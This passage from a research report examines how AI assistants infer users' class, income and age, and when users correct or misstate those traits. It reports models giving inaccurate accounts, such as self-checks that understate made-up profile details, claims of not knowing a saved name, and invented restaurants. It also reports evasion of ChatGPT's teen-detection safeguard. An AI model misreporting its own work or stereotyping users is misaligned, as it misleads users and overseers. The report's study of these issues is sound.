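Steering also restores the influence of false statements as effectively as that of true ones. If a developer built steering into an assistant, Marta could claim once to be poor, and later cues would have little effect. That would do little harm if she only wanted restaurant tips, but it would matter if the assistant were helping a charity decide who gets a grant.

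Such probes may work less well in real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained similar probes on plain statements like those in Neplenbroek and colleagues' introductions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on other statements of this kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. The tests compared the probes' output with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the scores don't measure whether those answers were correct. The table above is therefore good evidence that models retain a stated income, but weaker evidence about what they infer from an ordinary chat.

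Holmov and colleagues also found it hard to change what a model infers about one trait without changing what it infers about others. With their own steering method, they changed Llama's answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, but its answers about the other traits also changed 37% of the time on average. Trying to correct what an assistant infers about income could therefore change what it infers about education too.

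The model still guesses the traits of users who say nothing about themselves. When the researchers averaged the representations of many users, their probes classified the result as a European man with a middle income, though not with full confidence. Saying nothing may have worked better than lying in the tests with biographies because this default user gets good answers.

### Tailoring and loss

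Different answers can be fair. If Marta says she has $40 for dinner, she wants the assistant to leave out restaurants where the meal costs $90. This is *useful tailoring*, a difference that helps the user meet a need or stay within a limit she actually has. A difference is a *loss* if it gives her worse information or hides an opportunity she could have used.

Useful tailoring is easy to tell from worse service when the question is factual. The right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who is asking, so a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal is a loss for the user. A simpler explanation can be useful if it keeps the facts and the user finds it easier to follow. Recommendations are harder to judge, because a cheaper option may be what a poor user needs.

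Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three small open models to recommend universities for master's degrees. Their 360 simulated students differed in gender, nationality and financial background, which each student stated as high, moderate or low class. The researchers scored each recommended university from 0 to 1 by its place in an international ranking, and gave 0 to universities outside the top 1,200. The average scores were:

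| Model | High-class student | Low-class student | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 12% |

Mistral's scores correspond to universities ranked about 44th and 513th. The gap is much smaller for the other two models, so the 41% is not typical.

This difference in recommendations looks more like a loss to poor students than useful tailoring. The students had asked for places where they had "a good chance of acceptance", not for cheap ones, and their finances were not evidence of their grades. Some may be unable to pay the fees at a famous university, but Shailya and colleagues point out that many universities offer scholarships. A student who never hears of a university cannot apply for its scholarship.

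A student with little money could get more prestigious suggestions by claiming to be rich, but the assistant may then leave out scholarships and suggest universities she cannot afford. She would probably do better to state her grades, say how much she can pay, and ask for the best universities with funding. Every student in the main comparison stated a social class, so the comparison does not show whether leaving out her finances would work as well.

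Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, found a way to separate tailoring from stereotyping. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. The 320 simulated users differed in income, age, sex and whether they lived nearby. In the main comparison of users, each model chose ten restaurants from the same list of 100 real ones. Restaurants recommended to users who earned more than $200,000 were on average 117% more expensive, and had 37% fewer visitors, than those recommended to users who earned less than $25,000.

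Much of this could be sensible tailoring to what users can afford. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same budget for every user, high enough to cover most of the restaurants. If affordability were the only reason for the differences, they should have disappeared. But 8 of the 13 significant differences between groups remained, and the richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction than the poorest users did, so the models were also acting on assumptions about what rich and poor people like.

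This seems to conflict with the tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, in which a price limit nearly closed the gap in flight prices for most of the capable models. The results probably differ because a tight limit rules out expensive options for everyone, while a generous budget still allows stereotypes to affect a model's choice. A user can ensure a cheap meal by naming a low maximum, but a user who wants an expensive meal for a special occasion may have to say so, because stating that she can afford it is not always enough.

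Even then, a poor user might not gain by posing as a rich one. She would see more expensive and less popular restaurants, which might be no better. The remaining $13.30 is a loss only if she would have preferred something the model left out.

Some losses do not depend on how the user seems, so users cannot avoid them by pretending to be rich. When Chen and colleagues let the models name any restaurant, 31% of the suggestions matched no real place nearby. Invented restaurants were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer university graduates and fewer online reviews but, with other characteristics held equal, also in richer neighbourhoods. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than earlier models from the same companies, but still invented about 24% of their suggestions. Giving the model a list of real restaurants almost eliminated the problem.

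### Writing in the style of a class

People also ask assistants to write on their behalf, and may then want the text to match their own style. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5. They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions, some from communities and videos about poverty and frugality, and others from those about upper-class hobbies such as golf and sailing. They gave the models the first 25 words of each text to complete, then compared the results with the real endings on 94 features of style, such as word length and pronoun use.

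The models adapted slightly to the writer's class when the opening words were their only cue. Telling them to copy the style made little difference. When the researchers stated the writer's class, the models adapted more but often exaggerated. For example, all four models used shorter words than lower-class writers did, and longer words than upper-class writers did.

A user who tells an assistant she is upper class to get a more polished letter may thus get a caricature of upper-class writing. She would do better to ask for a formal letter, because that request describes the result she wants and requires no false claim.

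These small effects are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that models mirror a user's vocabulary and organisation. The requests in that study ranged from very poor to excellent English, while the real Reddit posts differed much less between classes. By one standard formula, the lower-class posts suited readers at US school grade 7.04 and the upper-class posts grade 7.18. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found that small differences in style can still affect the content of an answer.

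### What simulated users cannot show

Nearly all the users in these tests were invented, and some were probably caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of people who were "very uneducated", and they acknowledge that models tend to exaggerate when imitating people. Few real users would introduce themselves that way. Testing a model with such biographies can show that it can treat people differently, but not how often it does so with real users.

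Most of the simulated users also asked one question and accepted the answer. A real student could get a better list by asking why hers had no famous universities or by mentioning a scholarship. Zhou and colleagues note that this takes extra time and effort, so a worse first answer still puts her at a disadvantage. Following up also helps only students who notice that something is missing.

Tests with invented users can't show whether a model's guesses are accurate, because that requires real people who can check their own profiles. These tests also make lying look easier than it is. The researchers knew which trait they were testing and could freely replace a whole biography. A real user may not know which cues matter. People who tried to influence a price through their film ratings, for example, didn't know which cues mattered.

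## Surveys of assistant users and trials of designs that let them correct inferences

Tests with invented users show what a false claim could achieve, but not how many people make one. To find out, researchers have to survey real users or read their conversations. So far, such studies contain more about people hiding information about themselves from assistants than about people seeking better treatment.

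### Fake names and birthdays

In a survey of 1,009 American adults, 31% said they had given an AI platform a fake name or birthday, according to EMARKETER's *Personalized AI hits a ceiling as users resist tracking*. The survey was for Cloaked, which sells email aliases and other tools for hiding personal details.

Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI* describes its method in one short paragraph, without explaining how the company found respondents or whether it adjusted the results to match the population. Millennials made up 52% of the sample and Baby Boomers only 7%, so the respondents were much younger than the adult population. If younger people lie to AI platforms more often, the 31% figure is too high for American adults as a whole.

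Some respondents may also have said yes to every question. Pew Research Center (2026) tested ways of removing such people from opt-in online surveys, though it is unclear whether Cloaked used that kind of survey. If 5% of Cloaked's respondents always said yes, about 27% of the others would have said yes, so this problem alone would not change the result much.

People's reasons for giving false details matter more. Cloaked asked about "actions taken in response to AI privacy concerns". A fake name makes it harder for a company to connect a conversation with a person, but it does little to make that person look richer or better educated. The 31% is therefore a rough estimate of how many people give false details to protect their privacy. It isn't an upper limit on how many do so to get better treatment, because someone can invent a degree while using her real name.

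Privacy was also the motive in an experiment reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), which used chatbots designed to draw out personal information. Some participants gave pseudonyms, and one asked the chatbot to call them "Anonymous". More often, people kept their answers vague. Some said openly that the details they gave were fictitious, so they were not trying to mislead the chatbot. They said this only to two of the prying chatbots, and not to the harmless one or to a prying one that seemed empathetic. Others may have invented details without saying so, which would not be apparent from the conversations.

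There is much less evidence about invented jobs, degrees and incomes. People sometimes claim a credential they lack so that an assistant will answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Chat logs are a poor way to count false claims. If a user writes that she has five years of marketing experience, she may be telling the truth, lying, or drafting a cover letter for a fictional applicant, and a researcher would have to ask her which it was.

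### Can people foresee what a model infers?

People who want privacy or better treatment need to know what reveals their traits. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 American adults had this knowledge. Each participant read four short comments from a synthetic dataset. From each comment, a language model could infer one of eight traits, such as the writer's age, income or occupation. For example, "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" reveals the writer's education.

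Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the participant rated the revealed trait "likely" or "very likely". These are two of the five ratings, so someone choosing at random would be right 40% of the time.

The participants were right 48% of the time. They did best on location, at 67%. On the three parts of socioeconomic status, they did slightly better than chance for income and education, at between 42% and 50%, and much worse than chance for occupation, at 21%. About 14% of participants missed the revealed trait in all four comments, close to the 13% expected from random guessing. Participants with more education did no better, and neither did those who used chatbots more often.

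The researchers then told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that trait. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same task, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details and replaces or generalises them, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it found something to change.

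Successful rewrites removed the actual clue. One participant succeeded by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", while another kept "MBA", deleted "career-wise" and failed. In a taxi driver's comment, a participant changed driving people around to giving them rides, and the model still inferred the job.

Wang, Taft and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. They picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, which makes every strategy look better than it was. The last column of the table corrects for this approximately, by assuming that half of the sampled rewrites worked:

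| Strategy | Share of sampled rewrites | Worked in the sample | Rough rate in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% | 18% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% | 40% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% | 43% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% | 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% | 35% |

The last strategy, which the researchers call misdirection, is the closest to misrepresentation. Only 12 of the sampled rewrites used it, and 7 of those worked. Failures outnumbered successes by about 2.6 to 1 in the whole study, so when the sample is weighted to match that ratio, the 7 successes count as 2.7, against 5 failures. Misdirection seems to have worked less often than being vague, but with so few examples the difference could be due to chance. A rewrite counted as a success if it hid the true trait, even if the model did not infer the one the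 writer would have preferred.

Outside an experiment, nobody tells people which trait they are revealing, so they have to spot the risk before they can hide the trait. If those two skills are unrelated, someone would succeed at both about 13% of the time. The participants might have tried harder if the words had been their own, but they also knew that the study was about inference, which most users are not thinking about when they ask for a recipe.

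Caring about privacy does not seem to be enough to prevent accurate profiling either. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had more than 250 people use a simulated social network without telling them at first that a language model might profile them. The profiles were highly accurate, even though many participants had described themselves as protective of their data. Profiles tended to be more accurate for people who did more on the network.

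### How accurate the profiles are

Someone who contradicts an assistant's profile of them may be correcting an error rather than trying to mislead it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the profiles of 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European law and donated it. Of the 2,050 saved memories in the data, users had explicitly asked for only 4%, and ChatGPT had created the rest on its own. The memories of 62% of participants included economic details.

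Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This is reassuring about how accurately ChatGPT records users' statements, but a grounded memory can still be false, for example if Marta falsely claims to be a nurse and ChatGPT saves the claim.

Models do much worse when a task encourages them to guess. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts, such as a job and a hobby, about each of 150 invented people. The models then did six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's apartment. Another model checked every claim they made. The share of claims that went beyond what the three facts supported ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

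The error rate was 59% for the apartment and 27% for the gift. These rates are too high to use as an estimate of errors in ordinary profiles. Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without inventing something, and the researchers counted unsupported claims as errors even when they were true.

The models' checks of their own work are more worrying. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the outside judge classified 49% that way. A user who asks an assistant which parts of her profile it made up may therefore get a falsely reassuring answer. In a small pilot with two invented people, most models added 5 to 15 inferred details in each round of conversation, and those that added details fastest almost never removed any, though their instructions had told them to preserve earlier details.

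In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list each user's lasting traits from real conversations, then asked annotators whether the conversations supported them. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of traits when the conversations were real rather than simulated, so tests with simulated users probably make profiling look more accurate than it is.

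When annotators were uncertain about a trait, the most common reason, in 54% of cases, was that the model had overgeneralised, for example by concluding that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for facts about the user, for example by crediting her with five years of marketing experience because she had asked for a fictional cover letter. A user who makes such a request gives the model a false cue without misrepresenting herself.

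The annotators were outsiders, so they could judge the evidence for a trait but not whether the person actually had it. They agreed with one another only modestly. Still, many of the mistakes were easy to fix. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgements, used it to flag doubtful traits, and sent those back to the original model for revision. In a test with 250 traits, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

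### When a correction looks like a lie

Suppose an assistant infers from Marta's lowercase typing that she has little education, and she replies that she has a degree. A false claim would contradict the inference in the same way. The assistant cannot check whether she has a degree, so it has to either keep its inference or accept her correction.

Whether an assistant should believe users who contradict its profile of them depends on how often the profile is wrong. For example, an assistant might classify 1,000 users as having little education and be wrong about 300 of them. If 200 of those 300 correct the mistake, and 50 of the other 700 falsely claim a degree, then 250 users contradict the profile. An assistant that trusted its own guess over their statements would be wrong about 200 of them, or 80%.

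Suppose the profile is wrong about only 50 of the 1,000, and people correct errors and tell lies at the same rates as before. About 33 people would honestly correct it and 68 would lie, so only a third of those who contradict the profile would be telling the truth. A developer should therefore be more willing to believe corrections when its profiles are less accurate. Models often generalise from a single request, so believing the user is the better default for ordinary advice, where a false claim mostly affects the person who makes it.

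### Where people want an assistant to use what it knows

Some users would rather the assistant did not use the profile at all. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans about a set of 60 possible requests to a chatbot. About 66% wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", but only 21% wanted one to a request for computer code. On average, people wanted personalisation for 34% of objective questions and 48% of subjective ones. They wanted it more for travel and employment than for education or law.

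The study did not ask about income. It cites earlier research in which people considered the use of gender more acceptable than the use of income, but that research mostly treated such views as the same for every task. Someone might welcome cheaper dinner suggestions based on their income and still object to a list of less ambitious jobs.

The researchers then had 800 other people put the same 13 questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. They measured personalisation by how many of a person's recommendations fell outside the five most common answers. By this measure, the chatbots usually personalised more than people wanted. But the measure also counts random variation in the models' answers as personalisation, so the finding is weak.

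The cases where the chatbots tailored their answers too little are more convincing, because random variation in the answers would have hidden them. Most people wanted food advice tailored to them, but ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican cuisine to 378 of 387 people and Ethiopian to only four.

Recommendations rarely differed significantly between men and women or between Black and White users. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also gave them different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and there was preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes.

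These small differences are a reason to be cautious about tests with simulated users. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, the model behind ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* every time. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users got that recommendation, although half of them were Black. Tests that explicitly state a user's wealth or education may exaggerate class differences in the same way.

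The contrast also suggests that a stated trait affects an answer far more than one the assistant has to infer from past conversations. Users can get tailored advice by stating the relevant trait, but the answer may be a stereotype. Black participants worried more than White participants about both stereotyped and generic answers. The researchers call this a double bind, because turning personalisation on increases the risk of stereotyped answers and turning it off increases the risk of generic ones. The study dates from spring 2025, and newer assistants draw on much more of a user's history.

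### Ignoring, asking and showing

The simplest way to stop an assistant from misusing a guess about status is to have it ignore the guess. Users may lose little as a result. In 54.6% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues tested, which covered all kinds of traits and not just status, people judged a personalised response to be no better than a generic one. Language models rated the personalised responses much more favourably than people did, so a company that relies on automated ratings would overestimate what it loses by ignoring a profile.

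It is easier to stop a model from using a saved trait than from using a cue in the user's wording, since Neplenbroek and colleagues had little success in their tests when they steered models towards "no information".

Another option is to ask the user, but general questions produce poor answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues invited their 1,200 survey participants to write instructions on when a chatbot should personalise. About 22% wanted no personalisation for work, and 9% wanted it only for work. Many answers were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

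A narrow question at the right moment should work better. If Marta asks for a flight and the assistant asks how much she wants to spend, she can answer easily, and the assistant doesn't need to guess whether she is rich. She would have little reason to give a false figure, since the assistant would then search for flights she doesn't want. She would have more reason to lie if the agent worked for the seller.

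Asking helps only if the assistant then follows what the user said. ChatGPT told 39% of users who had entered their name in its settings that it did not know their name. It produced a name for 36 of 149 users who had not entered one, and 15 of those names were wrong. Steering can make a model hold on to a stated identity more reliably, even when the statement is false.

A company can also show users their profile and let them edit it. ChatGPT already had a list of saved memories in 2025, but 68% of the ChatGPT users in the study did not know it existed, including 55% of those with saved memories. After looking at the list, 23% wanted to edit it for privacy reasons and another 36% thought they might.

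Seeing the results of personalisation affected people much more than reading the list did. After reviewing their memories, 91% said they would keep using the feature. By the end of the study, after seeing a series of personalised answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. A list of facts gives people little idea of how the assistant will use those facts. Showing the guess beside the answer it affected might help more, with a note such as "I chose cheaper hotels because I assumed you were on a tight budget".

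In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard that sat beside the chat and displayed the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers read these guesses from the model's internal activations. Users could change a guess and see how the answers changed. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing the guesses, felt more in control, and found that it helped them notice biased answers.

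The dashboard spares users from having to work out what their words reveal, which most participants in the rewriting study could not do. It also makes misrepresentation very easy. Marta could set her status to "high" with one click, whether or not it was true, and compare the two answers to see what the assistant had been withholding.

### Age checks as a test of demanding proof

When a false claim could do serious harm, a company may demand proof. The largest recent example concerns age. OpenAI restricts some content for users under 18. Teenagers can get around this by claiming to be adults, and adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers need a way to correct the mistake.

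In October 2025, OpenAI said it was building a system to predict users' ages (Fortune, 2025). The company would treat users as under 18 if it was unsure, and let adults prove their age. It began to introduce the system in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the cues include how long an account has existed, what times of day someone uses it, and the user's stated age.

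A prediction can override the date of birth a user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users can see their age category in the settings but cannot edit their date of birth there. To correct the error, an adult classified as a teenager has to verify their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

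OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. There is no comparable figure for adults mistaken for teenagers, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described complaints from adults stuck in the restricted version.

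Even a low error rate among adults can affect many honest people. Suppose 1,000 accounts belong to 900 adults and 100 teenagers. If the system misses 12% of the teenagers, it correctly restricts 88. If it also misclassifies 5% of the adults, it restricts 45 of them, so about a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults. Those adults must accept the restrictions or hand over a selfie or an ID to correct the system's mistake. A company that lowers its threshold to catch more teenagers will also restrict more adults.

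ChatGPT's system for detecting teenagers seems to have been easy to evade. In tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers behaved like young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days in the late summer of 2026, they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle-school homework, puberty and locker combinations. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

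The chatbot itself had picked up this information. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one of its replies: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." Fowler works with the institute that ran the test, so his account is not independent evidence. The reply shows that the model writing the answers and the system setting a user's permissions can work from different inferences about her. Correcting the assistant in conversation may therefore leave the more important record, the one used to set permissions, unchanged.

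The test shows that the design can treat corrections unevenly. Entering a false birth year once was enough to get an adult account, and repeated statements that the user was 13 did not undo it. An adult whom the system misclassifies as a minor cannot fix the error with a statement either and has to prove her age. The test does not show how often real teenagers escape detection, because it covered only a few accounts for a week, and the testers may not have imitated well the account history and patterns of use that the system also considers.

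Some of this process would also work for proving income. An outside company could confirm that a grant applicant earns less than $30,000 without passing her payslip to the assistant. But age is unusually easy to prove, because a date of birth never changes and most adults have a document that states it. Income can change in a month, and people with casual work may have no payslip. Someone who lost her job last week could fail the check because her most recent document still shows a good salary.
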